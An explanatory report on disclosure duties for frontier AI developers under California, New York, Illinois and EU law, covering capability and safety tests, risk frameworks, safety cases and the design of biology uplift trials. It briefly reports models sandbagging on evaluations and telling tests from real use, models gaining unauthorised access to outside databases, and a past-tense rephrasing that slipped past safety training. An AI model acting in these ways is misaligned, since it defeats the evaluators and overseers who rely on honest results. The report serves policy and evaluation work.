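# Transparency requirements for high-stakes AI: capability tests, safety tests, risk management and safety cases

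## What developers are asked to disclose, and why

Transparency requirements for high-stakes AI require the companies that build the most powerful AI models to disclose what a model can do, how it behaves in tests, how the company manages risk, and why the company believes the model is safe enough. Until recently, disclosure was mostly voluntary. California, New York and Illinois now require some of these disclosures, as the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, describes in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The European Union has its own rules.

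The stakes depend partly on what a system can do and partly on where people use it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a knife, which is more dangerous on a playground. Software that screens job applicants can do real harm to the people it rejects, but the laws on frontier AI concern catastrophes involving general-purpose models, which are rarer and larger.

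The legal definitions are fairly exact. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) became law in September 2025, and its text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. Under the act, a frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning by the developer. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's work on such a model, or its use, will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind:

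- the model gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- the model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

The act excludes risks from information that anyone could find in much the same form from a source other than another such model. This shifts attention from whether an answer is dangerous to how much risk the model adds. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that policymakers focus on this "marginal risk", meaning the risk beyond what society already lives with from older technologies such as search engines.

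### Four disclosures about one model

In a hypothetical case, a developer wants to offer its model, Heron, to anyone with an account. Staff notice that Heron is good at troubleshooting laboratory work and worry that it could help someone with no training produce a dangerous virus.

A **capability test** measures whether Heron can give that help when testers draw out its best performance. They usually switch the safeguards off, because a refusal reveals little about what the model knows. The most direct version gives novices a real task and compares those who have the model with those who don't. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks in a physical laboratory on tasks that together model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them had the internet, and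 half also had leading AI models without their safety filters. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without it. So few people finished that the result was largely inconclusive. A later analysis pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62.

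A different test of models from the same year gave a very different answer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, set novices biology problems to solve at a computer, and those with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. The two results are compatible: advice that answers a written question may not steady an untrained hand at the bench. But Heron's developer could truthfully report either "no significant effect" or "a fourfold improvement", depending on which test it ran. (Current models are considerably stronger than those in both studies, so neither figure describes them.)

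A **safety test** measures whether Heron still gives the dangerous help when it is set up as it will be for customers, with refusal training, filters and monitoring switched on. Testers try ordinary requests and then attacks. Zhang and colleagues also found that 89.6% of their participants reported little difficulty in getting information of possible use for harm despite the models' safeguards. These self-reports do not establish that the information would have been enough to hurt anyone, but they suggest that the safeguards of the time were weak.

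Suppose Heron does better and refuses 99 of 100 direct requests. It still has the underlying ability, and a thief who copied its weights (the learned numbers that make it work) could remove the refusals. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, also warns that a team that attacks a model and finds no problems has not shown that the risk is low, particularly if it had little time or access. The report cites research in which just rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense got it past a model's safety training.

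A **risk management framework** is a company's standing rules for responding to results like these. For example, the company might commit not to release a model that gives novices substantial help towards a biological weapon until certain protections have passed certain tests. The framework covers every frontier model the company makes, so it contains no finding about Heron. A company could publish a good framework and then test Heron carelessly. It could also set the threshold for "substantial help" so high that no model would ever reach it.

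Frameworks are useful when the evidence is unclear, which is often. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Nobody had shown that the models were dangerous in this way, so the companies had to decide what to do without knowing whether they were.

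A **safety case** is the developer's argument that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) takes the idea from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, which assume a system is unsafe until someone argues convincingly otherwise. Heron's developer might argue that the safeguards block a novice from getting material help through the product, that the one attack that beat the safeguards takes skills such a novice lacks, that the weights are protected well enough to make theft unlikely, and that the remaining risk is small enough to accept. Each of these claims needs evidence, and a critic can challenge any of them.

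This is why a low score on a capability test is not a safety case. If Heron did not help the novices in its developer's trial, the reason may be that they differed from the people one should worry about, or that they used the model poorly. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, models alone often beat the novices using them, so the novices were not getting all they could from the models. Heron may also have performed below its ability. Bengio and colleagues report experiments in which models underperformed on evaluations, and they note that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. A high score, in turn, does not show that Heron is unsafe to release, because its safeguards may work.

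Buhl and colleagues insist that a safety case must justify the company's framework as well as show compliance with it. The safety case must explain why a model that stays below the company's thresholds, or has the promised protections, poses no unacceptable risk. A sceptic will most want to see this explanation, which a bare statement of compliance leaves out.

Redwood Research, an AI safety group, argues in *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* that transparency about safety cases alone would be bad for public understanding. It prefers risk reports, which compile the evidence on how much catastrophic risk a company's models pose now and in the near future. A company that has to argue that its models are safe has a reason to select favorable evidence. The counterargument is that an explicit argument gives critics specific claims to challenge.

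### The information gap

The company that made Heron holds almost all the evidence about it. Its staff know what data they used, what went wrong during training and how the model did on internal tests. Outsiders cannot easily reproduce this, because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars and because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, the leading companies have internal models more capable than those they sell. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) describes how outsiders still lack visibility into companies' internal use of such models, including for AI research.

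*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares this with aviation, where regulators may inspect new aircraft technology themselves. As an example of what happens without such access, it cites the EU's AI Act, whose early drafts did not address general-purpose models. The concern crosses political lines. *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2024) was written by a policy analyst and a former OpenAI researcher who had disagreed about an earlier California bill. They agreed that an uninformed public might pass harmful laws, or fail to pass one it needed. They proposed that companies tell the public when a model first reaches a major new capability, and that they publish their safety cases, with redactions.

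Governments therefore face what Bengio and colleagues call an evidence dilemma. Acting early may entrench rules that do not work, while waiting for firm evidence may allow the harm to happen first. The case for waiting has weakened. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) notes documented cases of models exploiting previously unknown software flaws and gaining unauthorised access to outside databases, risks that were hypothetical a year earlier. These incidents show that there is a problem, but not which rule would fix it.

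Voluntary disclosure still leaves much unreported. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scoring of major developers, gave them a low average of 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. Some of the fall may come from changes to the index, which added new indicators and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time, so the fall is weak evidence that any given company became more secretive.

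Developers often lack evidence too. They cannot always predict what a model will do or reliably estimate how likely it is to misbehave. Disclosure requirements can get companies to share what they know with the public, and may push them to run tests they would otherwise have skipped, but companies cannot disclose answers that nobody has.

### The California Report and "trust but verify"

The most influential American argument for disclosure is in the California Report, published in June 2025. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the earlier California bill, in September 2024 and asked Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes to lead a study of how the state should govern AI. Their working group produced the report.

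Bommasani and colleagues base much of their case on history. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, while in public the companies paid for statements that stressed uncertainty. The first American health warning, in 1966, was a single line on the packet, and the main legal settlement came only in 1998. Researchers at ExxonMobil modelled global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, but the company kept describing such projections as speculative. Bommasani and colleagues conclude from the tobacco case that companies should have to share their internal findings about risk, and from the energy case that someone independent should check those findings. They add that they do not attribute the same motives to AI companies.

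The tobacco analogy fits AI developers' incentives well, but it fits their knowledge less well. The tobacco companies hid what they knew, whereas an AI developer may not know whether its model is dangerous. If anything, this makes the second lesson more important than the first, because outside testers can find problems the developer has missed as well as those it would prefer to keep quiet.

The report's principle is "trust but verify". Developers, who know the technology best, report on their own models and safety practices, and outside assessors, whistleblowers and reports of incidents after release provide a check on them. Some scholars object that a focus on transparency will lead to "transparency washing", where companies publish a great deal but change nothing of substance. Bommasani and colleagues reply that public disclosure, with a plan for how to use it, makes real accountability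 more likely, though they accept that transparency often falls short without outside checks. They also worry that readers will mistake a pre-release test for a guarantee of safety, so they want developers to state how long any outside testers had with the model, who paid them, and what limits applied to what they could publish. At the time, many companies' terms of service effectively threatened to ban independent safety researchers, and the report favours legal protection for such work.

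Critics of disclosure point to leaked vulnerabilities, lost trade secrets, compelled speech (which raises problems under the First Amendment to the US Constitution) and cost. The report replies that industry practice is still so immature that companies could disclose much more before giving up anything of value. It argues that they already produce much of the information for their own use, lose little by publishing what competitors already know, and can send sensitive material to the government alone. This is convincing for a general account of how a company tests its models, but less so for a safety case. A safety case may have to explain exactly why a safeguard withstands a particular attack. It also contains many judgements, and American courts are more favourable to mandates to disclose plain facts. The report also predicts a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety once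 everyone can compare them. That is a reasonable hope, but the historical cases do not demonstrate it.

The argument soon shaped a law. In July 2025 Senator Scott Wiener announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* that he had rebuilt SB 53 on the report's approach. Two days earlier the developer Anthropic had proposed something similar in *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), including a public framework and a public summary of tests for each model. One reason it gave was that a legal duty would stop companies from withdrawing disclosures as their models became more powerful. Anthropic also wanted the rules to stay light and flexible. A company could be expected to want this, but tests go out of date quickly, which gives the point some independent support.

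Developers disclose information to the public, government and outside reviewers. The public, including the journalists and academics who are often first to spot a harm, can read a large developer's framework and its report on each new frontier model. Government also receives some material in confidence, such as the summaries of risk from internal use that large developers must send to California's Office of Emergency Services. Outside reviewers examine models and evidence more closely to check the developer's claims. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes the laws California passed in September 2026 on who may audit AI companies.

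## Finding out which disclosure laws apply

Whether the law requires a developer to make any of these disclosures depends mainly on the computing power used to train the model, the company's revenue, where it offers the model, and what it has just done with the model. Computing power is the first thing to check because it rules out nearly every company.

### How much computing power trained the model?

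The laws count training operations, meaning individual additions and multiplications. For the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, engineers use a simple estimate:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. For each token, the model does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more, for a total of 6 operations per parameter per token. If Heron, the hypothetical model from the previous section, has a trillion parameters (10^12) and learned from 20 trillion tokens (2×10^13), its training took about 1.2×10^26 operations. That is 20% over the three state laws' threshold of 10^26 and twelve times the EU's threshold of 10^25.

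The estimate will be badly wrong if it uses the wrong parameter count. Many large models use only some of their parameters on each token, and only those count in the formula. If Heron used a tenth of its trillion parameters on each token, the estimate would fall to 1.2×10^25, which is below the state threshold and just above the European one.

A developer can check the result against its hardware use by multiplying the number of chips, the running time, each chip's top speed and the share of that speed it achieved. For example, 30,000 chips with a top speed of 10^15 operations a second each, running at 40% of that speed, would need about 116 days to train Heron. The European Commission (2025) covers both approaches in an annex to its guidelines on general-purpose models. The definitions in the state laws don't prescribe a method, so a developer near the threshold would be wise to calculate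 the figure both ways and keep a record of the calculations.

The California, New York and Illinois laws all count the developer's later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications towards the threshold. A model that took 9×10^25 operations to pre-train therefore becomes a frontier model if the developer uses another 1.5×10^25 on reinforcement learning. The formula above undercounts reinforcement learning because it leaves out the computing the model uses to generate practice answers. It is unclear whether the laws count that computing, but they cover computing "for" reinforcement learning, so the cautious course is to include it.

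The rules are less clear for a company that fine-tunes somebody else's model. In California and New York, a frontier developer is someone who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model and who has used, or intends to use, that much computing power on it. A start-up that uses a little computing power to fine-tune another company's open model probably falls outside this definition. The definition in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Senate Bill 315, or SB 315) leaves out the condition about how much computing power the person has used or intends to use. I would be surprised if a court read it much differently, but the wording gives the start-up less to rely on.

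The EU has a clearer rule. Someone who modifies another company's general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. For Heron, that threshold would be 4×10^25 operations, far more than ordinary fine-tuning takes. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* adds that a modifier who exceeds the threshold on one of the most powerful models must meet all the duties for that class, including notifying the Commission.

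Computing power is a rough proxy for danger, because a developer can train a small model on the outputs of a large one and get much of its ability with far fewer operations. California's legislators acknowledged in the findings of SB 53, which AGORA reproduces, that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page describes a yearly review of the act's definitions, with the first recommendations due by 1 January 2027. The department must consider whether outsiders can verify that a law covers a given model. At present they often cannot, because only the developer knows the parameter and token counts. The department's recommendations go to the Legislature and do not change the threshold by themselves.

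### How much revenue does the developer have?

The state laws put their heavier duties on large frontier developers, whose gross revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. The total includes revenue from outside AI and the revenue of affiliates, meaning companies that control the developer, that it controls, or that share an owner with it. A ten-person laboratory owned by a large retailer could therefore be a large frontier developer.

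Because the test uses the previous year's revenue, a company that first passes $500 million during 2026 counts as a large developer from 1 January 2027. California and New York give it no grace period to write a framework.

A frontier developer below the threshold for a large developer still has to publish a short transparency report, report critical safety incidents, and avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the main civil penalties in all three laws apply only to large developers, so smaller ones face little penalty for breaking these rules.

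The EU's duties for general-purpose models have no revenue floor. A company with no sales at all can be subject to them.

### Where does the developer offer the model?

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* applies only to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. Illinois uses the same test for the disclosure statement that large developers must file, though not in its definitions. The law firm Latham & Watkins, in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), reads the test as a condition of the whole Illinois act. The definitions and disclosure section of California's SB 53 contain no such test, which matters little for the many leading developers headquartered in California.

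In practice, all three laws apply to a model that anyone in the United States can use online. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes the result as a de facto national standard. New York exempts academic research at the state's accredited colleges and universities.

*Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) explains that the EU AI Act's safety requirements apply to every company that has used at least 10^25 operations to train a model deployed in the EU. The Act calls these general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A company is exempt only if it gets a waiver from the European AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for these models.

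A voluntary Code of Practice gives developers one way to comply with the Act. Kodama and Chen list OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories to its safety chapter. Meta declined to sign, so it must show compliance by other adequate means, for instance by comparing its own measures with the Code's. It can also expect more requests for information. The Code also covers harmful manipulation, which has no equivalent in the state laws' list of catastrophic risks.

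### What triggers a duty?

The state laws require disclosure mainly when a developer deploys a model. A developer must publish its transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software.

Suppose Heron's developer lets a biosecurity group test the model in January. This is not deployment, because all three laws exclude access whose primary purpose is evaluating the model. If the developer then lets 20 paying customers try Heron in February, it has probably deployed the model, even if it calls the programme a beta and plans a public launch for March. Use by the company's own staff never triggers a transparency report, but it is covered by the framework and by the periodic risk summaries that large developers send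 to the state.

The laws do not define a "substantially modified" version, but they require each large developer to explain in its framework how it decides what counts as one. This gives the company a good deal of control over when the disclosure requirements apply, although it has to follow the rule it publishes. A smaller frontier developer does not have to publish a framework, so it has to make the judgement without one.

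Some duties apply even when a developer doesn't release a model. A large developer must review its framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. In New York and Illinois, it must also have a disclosure statement on file before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and includes nothing about risk.

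In the EU, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching 10^25 operations, or of learning that it will. A company planning a training run of Heron's size knows before the run begins that the model will reach this threshold, so its notification may be due many months before release.

### The contents of a transparency report

SB 53's disclosure section is the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish a report on its website that contains:

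- the address of the developer's website;
- a way for a person to contact the developer;
- the model's release date;
- the languages it supports;
- the kinds of output it supports, such as text or images;
- its intended uses;
- any general restrictions or conditions on its use.

A large frontier developer must add summaries of:

- its assessments of catastrophic risk from the model, conducted under its framework;
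- the results of those assessments;
- the extent to which third-party evaluators took part;
- any other steps it took to meet the framework's requirements for this model.

A system card that contains all this is enough, and the developer may redact some kinds of sensitive material. New York and Illinois copied both lists almost word for word. Illinois also requires large developers' summaries to be machine-readable.

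Nothing in the shorter list concerns danger, so a company with $400 million in revenue could release a model as capable as Heron and comply with the transparency-report duty without publishing any test results. Even a large developer has to publish only summaries of the assessments that its own framework requires. If the framework doesn't require a trial with novices, the developer doesn't have to run one to complete the report.

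No law covered here, including the EU's AI Act, requires a safety case by name. The disclosure sections of SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws do not mention one. The nearest equivalent is the Model Report under the Code of Practice, in which a signatory must justify its decision that the model's systemic risks are acceptable.

### Start dates

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
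|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Start** | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | 2 August 2025; Commission can fine since 2 August 2026 |
| **Training operations** | More than 10^26 | More than 10^26 | More than 10^26 | 10^25 for systemic-risk duties |
| **Revenue line for heavier duties** | More than $500 million | More than $500 million | More than $500 million | None |
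| **Main trigger** | Deployment | Deployment | Deployment | Reaching 10^25 operations; release in the EU |
| **Report on each model** | Public transparency report | Public transparency report | Public transparency report, with machine-readable summaries from large developers | Model Report to the AI Office, for signatories |
| **Filing about the company or model** | None | Disclosure statement, renewed every two years | Disclosure statement, renewed every year | Notification to the Commission |
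| **Main government recipient** | Office of Emergency Services | Office within the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security | European AI Office |

Older summaries of the New York law are unreliable because the law has since changed. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 and the final one on 27 March 2026 (Mondaq, 2026). The final version introduced the current computing and revenue thresholds and changed the start date from 90 days after enactment to a fixed date. The new office can also add reporting requirements through rules, so a developer should check the office's rules as well as the statute.

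Illinois is harder because law firms' summaries give different impressions of when transparency reports are first due. Davis Wright Tremaine's summary lists them among the duties "beginning January 1, 2028", so a reader could easily conclude that none is due until then. Latham & Watkins applies the 2028 date only to the framework and the audit.

The official text supports the second reading. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its subsections on the framework and the audit take effect on 1 January 2028. The requirements for transparency reports and for summaries of risk from internal use have no separate date, so they take effect with the act.

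During 2027, Illinois requires a large developer's transparency report to summarise assessments made under the developer's framework, but does not yet require the developer to have a framework. A developer might argue that it therefore has nothing to summarise until 2028, but this argument would be weak if it already has a framework because of California or New York law, as nearly all large developers do in practice.

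### "High-risk" systems in the EU

The EU's AI Act has a separate set of rules for "high-risk" systems. Whether a system is high-risk depends on what it is for, regardless of how much computing power went into it. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives examples such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who gets a loan, and AI safety components in robot-assisted surgery. A small model can therefore be high-risk, and Heron, as a general-purpose model, is not high-risk merely because it is powerful.

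Four parts of the Act contain most of the documentation duties:

- **Article 9** requires a risk management system that runs throughout the system's life. The provider has to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse, reduce them, test the system against measures chosen in advance, and judge whether the residual risk is acceptable.
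- **Article 11** requires technical documentation before the system goes on the market, which the provider must then keep up to date.
- **Annex IV** lists what that documentation must contain. This includes the system's purpose and design, its data, its testing and performance, the arrangements for human oversight, the Article 9 risk management system, and the plan for monitoring after release.
- **Article 13** requires instructions for the organisations that use the system, covering its capabilities, its limits, its accuracy and the circumstances in which it could cause harm.

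The technical documentation is for regulators and the instructions are for customers, so the public may see neither. These rules go further than the state laws in one respect, because the provider must judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. But they do not require the provider to present that judgement as a structured argument that a critic could challenge.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them shortly before many were due to begin in August 2026. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the new dates are:

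- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit, education and law enforcement;
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices, toys and lifts.

Both dates are fixed. Late technical standards were one reason for the delay, but the new dates do not depend on when those standards are published, so companies should not count on another extension. Systems already on the market by the relevant date generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The amendments also simplify paperwork for small and medium-sized companies and those slightly larger, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) page.

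If a recruitment company builds a CV-sorting tool on Heron, the tool's provider must produce these documents. Heron's developer would have to produce them only if it sold such a tool itself.

### A worked example

Suppose that Heron's developer had $600 million in revenue in 2026, has signed the Code of Practice, and releases the model on 15 March 2027 to customers across the United States and the EU. Heron took 1.2×10^26 operations to train. The company is therefore a large frontier developer in all three states, and Heron is far above the EU's compute threshold.

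| Document | Date | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Notification that Heron meets the 10^25 line | Within two weeks of the developer knowing, probably in 2026 | European Commission |
| Frontier AI framework | In place by 1 January 2027 for California and New York; Illinois requires it from 1 January 2028 | Public, on the developer's website |
| New York disclosure statement | From 1 January 2027, before the developer develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state | Office within the Department of Financial Services |
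| Illinois disclosure statement | From 1 January 2027, on the same condition | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| Transparency report, with the large developer's summaries | By 15 March 2027 | Public, on the developer's website |
| Summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another permitted schedule | The responsible office in each of the three states |
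| Technical documentation | Ready by 15 March 2027 | AI Office on request, with a version for companies that build on Heron |
| Summary of training content | By 15 March 2027 | Public |
| Model Report under the Code | By 15 March 2027 | AI Office |

One transparency report can serve all three states if its summaries are machine-readable. The due dates of the disclosure statements depend on what the company did before the launch. If it already ran an earlier frontier model in New York and Illinois, or trained Heron there, it needed both statements on 1 January. If Heron is its first frontier model and it did all the work elsewhere, it needs them by 15 March.

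The laws set an interval for the internal-use summaries but no date for the first one. On a cautious reading, New York and Illinois should each receive one by the end of March 2027, three months after their laws take effect. The Illinois audit requirement does not begin until 1 January 2028.

Revenue affects the company's American obligations more than any other fact. If the company had taken in $400 million in 2026, the three states would require only the seven-item transparency report at launch, with no framework, disclosure statements or risk summaries. Its European obligations would be the same. If its revenue then passed $500 million during 2027, it would become a large developer on 1 January 2028, and its framework would be due in all three states that day.

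## Running and reporting capability tests

The laws require a large developer to summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, but they let the developer choose the tests. Readers therefore have to judge the method as well as the score.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities, with 28 criteria in six groups. A grader gives a developer's report one point, half a point or nothing on each criterion. The total measures how well the developer describes its tests, so a poor test can earn full marks if the description is complete. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied the standard to three reports that came out in spring 2025, before STREAM existed.

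STREAM covers benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a marking scheme, and gives only preliminary advice on trials with human participants. *What information should AI evaluators share?* is less detailed but applies to all kinds of evaluation. ISED, a Canadian government department, published it as part of a series by an international network of evaluators.

### Stating the threat and choosing the tasks

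A capability test needs to specify an actor and a harm. The question "Is Heron good at biology?" is too vague to test. McCaslin and colleagues want a report to name at least the type of actor, the route to misuse and the abilities that would make the model dangerous. In their invented example, the actor is a small group with about $15,000 and no more than an undergraduate science degree. The group's main obstacle is laboratory technique.

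*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, adds that testers should record what the actor already has and which barriers would remain after the model helped. A model that designs experiments does little for someone with no laboratory but could greatly help a trained team with equipment and materials.

Testers can't ask people to make a weapon, so they choose tasks that stand in for the dangerous ones. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, participants tried to produce an adeno-associated virus, which laboratories use for gene therapy. The choice of stand-in can determine the result. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. The study did not test whether anyone could carry out the protocol.

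A test report needs to include a sample question (with dangerous details removed), the number of questions, the answer format and the marking method. When testing its o3 model, OpenAI converted a published multiple-choice test on laboratory protocols to open-ended questions. The change probably improved the test, but readers had to know about it to compare the scores with the published ones. If another AI model marks the answers, the report should name it and state how often it agreed with human experts, because McCaslin and colleagues cite evidence that models favour answers from their own model family.

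### Fixing the threshold beforehand

Before the test, the developer should write down which scores would be strong evidence that the model has or lacks the ability. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice test on laboratory troubleshooting where novices score 60%. A model that scores below 60% almost certainly can't give expert advice, because the test is much easier than real laboratory work. A score above 60% is only weak evidence that it can, so the developer needs a harder test.

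Easy tests stop being useful once models pass them. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, notes that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Companies used to cite scores below expert level as evidence of low risk, but on most biology benchmarks they no longer can. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reports that frontier models score about 52% on one such test, the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with about 22% for experts. Models could still improve a lot on this test, and it can still be used to distinguish better models from worse ones, so it isn't saturated in the usual sense, but it can no longer be used to rule out expert-level knowledge.

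A developer can also change a threshold after seeing the result. Suppose Heron's developer planned to use a threshold of 60%, Heron scores 64%, and the developer then decides that 70% would be more realistic. The change might be justified, for instance if some of the questions turned out to be faulty. Readers can judge whether it was only if the report gives the original threshold, the score and the reason for the change. Registering the threshold with an outside body before the test makes any change much easier to check.

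The trial by Hong and colleagues shows why registration matters. Their registered main outcome was completion of the core sequence of tasks, and the group with AI did no better on it. But among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 79.7% of those with AI managed to grow cells to the required standard, compared with 62.5% of those without (P = 0.025). A team that chose its main outcome after seeing the data could have presented either result as its main finding. The trial also compared the groups on four individual tasks. Even if AI made no difference to any of them, four independent tests at the usual 5% level would have a 19% chance of producing at least one "significant" difference.

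### Eliciting the model's best performance

Elicitation means drawing out a model's best performance with prompts, tools, extra training and computing time. Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is, sometimes by a large margin.

ARC-AGI-3, a harmless puzzle test, gives the clearest recent illustration. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, describes it as a set of interactive environments with no stated rules or goal, which test planning, memory and exploration. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard one, according to figures from the test's organiser that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). The gap was even larger for the earlier GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives its score on the standard setup as 62.7%,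 while Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, reports 99.9% with OpenAI's own. (A harness is the software that shows the model each puzzle and passes back its moves.)

Memory can account for much of the difference. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes an experiment with another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and eventually deleted its older moves. When testers kept the reasoning and condensed the history instead of deleting it, the score on the public puzzles rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much output.

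A standard setup is fair for ranking models, but the best score the threat actor could plausibly get is more relevant for judging risk. A competent programmer could build a better harness (the software around the model) than the standard one. If a developer had set a danger threshold of 80% on a test like this, GPT-6.2 Astra would have scored well below it or far above it, depending on the harness.

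McCaslin and colleagues want test reports to include the exact version of the model, the prompts, the tools, the number of attempts, the limits on computing, and any extra training. They also want results under more than one setup. In their invented example, a model's average score is 47.3% under standard conditions and 63.7% with better supporting software, more computing and the best of five attempts.

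A test report should state which safeguards were on. Retraining a model to remove its refusals can make it slightly worse at the task. McCaslin and colleagues point to two tests on which an OpenAI model did better with its safeguards than without them, so both versions are worth testing.

A model may also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging, particularly if it notices it is being tested. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* raises this possibility for Claude Opus 4.6, which did worse than expected in an uplift trial, although the result could have other causes. An unexplained drop in scores from one model to the next is a reason to investigate. Testers can read the transcripts for signs that the model gave up early, or train it on examples of good answers and see whether its score jumps. If it doesn't, that is only weak evidence that the model was trying, since the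 training may have been inadequate.

### Comparing the model with people

A score of 52% means little without a comparison. Developers can compare a model's score with the scores of experts, novices or an older model whose risks are better understood. They can also measure how much better people do with the model than without it, which is usually called uplift. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids the word because it implies an improvement that the evidence doesn't always show.

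Reports need to describe the participants as carefully as the model, because "novice" has covered quite different groups. Zhang and colleagues used the word for ten people from fields such as philosophy, and also for 47 people who had science or technical backgrounds and could program. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, 81% of the novices were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields.

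That trial is the largest public test of whether AI helps novices with this kind of laboratory work. Its main result was inconclusive, but its design is a good model. All participants had four hours of training in using AI before the researchers randomly assigned them to work with or without it. The assessors did not know which group a participant was in. Participants got a goal for each task but no protocol, and had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could make as many attempts as they liked. The 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions counted as failures, so the researchers could not leave the weakest participants out of the results.

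The partial results favoured AI more than the main one did. Participants with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and they finished the cell-growing task about six days sooner. The models were much less useful for molecular cloning, where they often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

A METR staff member helped run the trial, and METR warns that trials like this may underestimate how much AI can help a determined person. For example, 40% of the participants with AI never uploaded a photograph of their work for the model to examine. Models have also improved since the trial. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites later work in which frontier models could accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus from commercially made DNA.

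### What a null result allows

Suppose Heron attempts a dangerous task 60 times and fails every time. If its true success rate is p, the chance of 60 failures in a row is (1 − p)^60. The highest rate still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^60 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%

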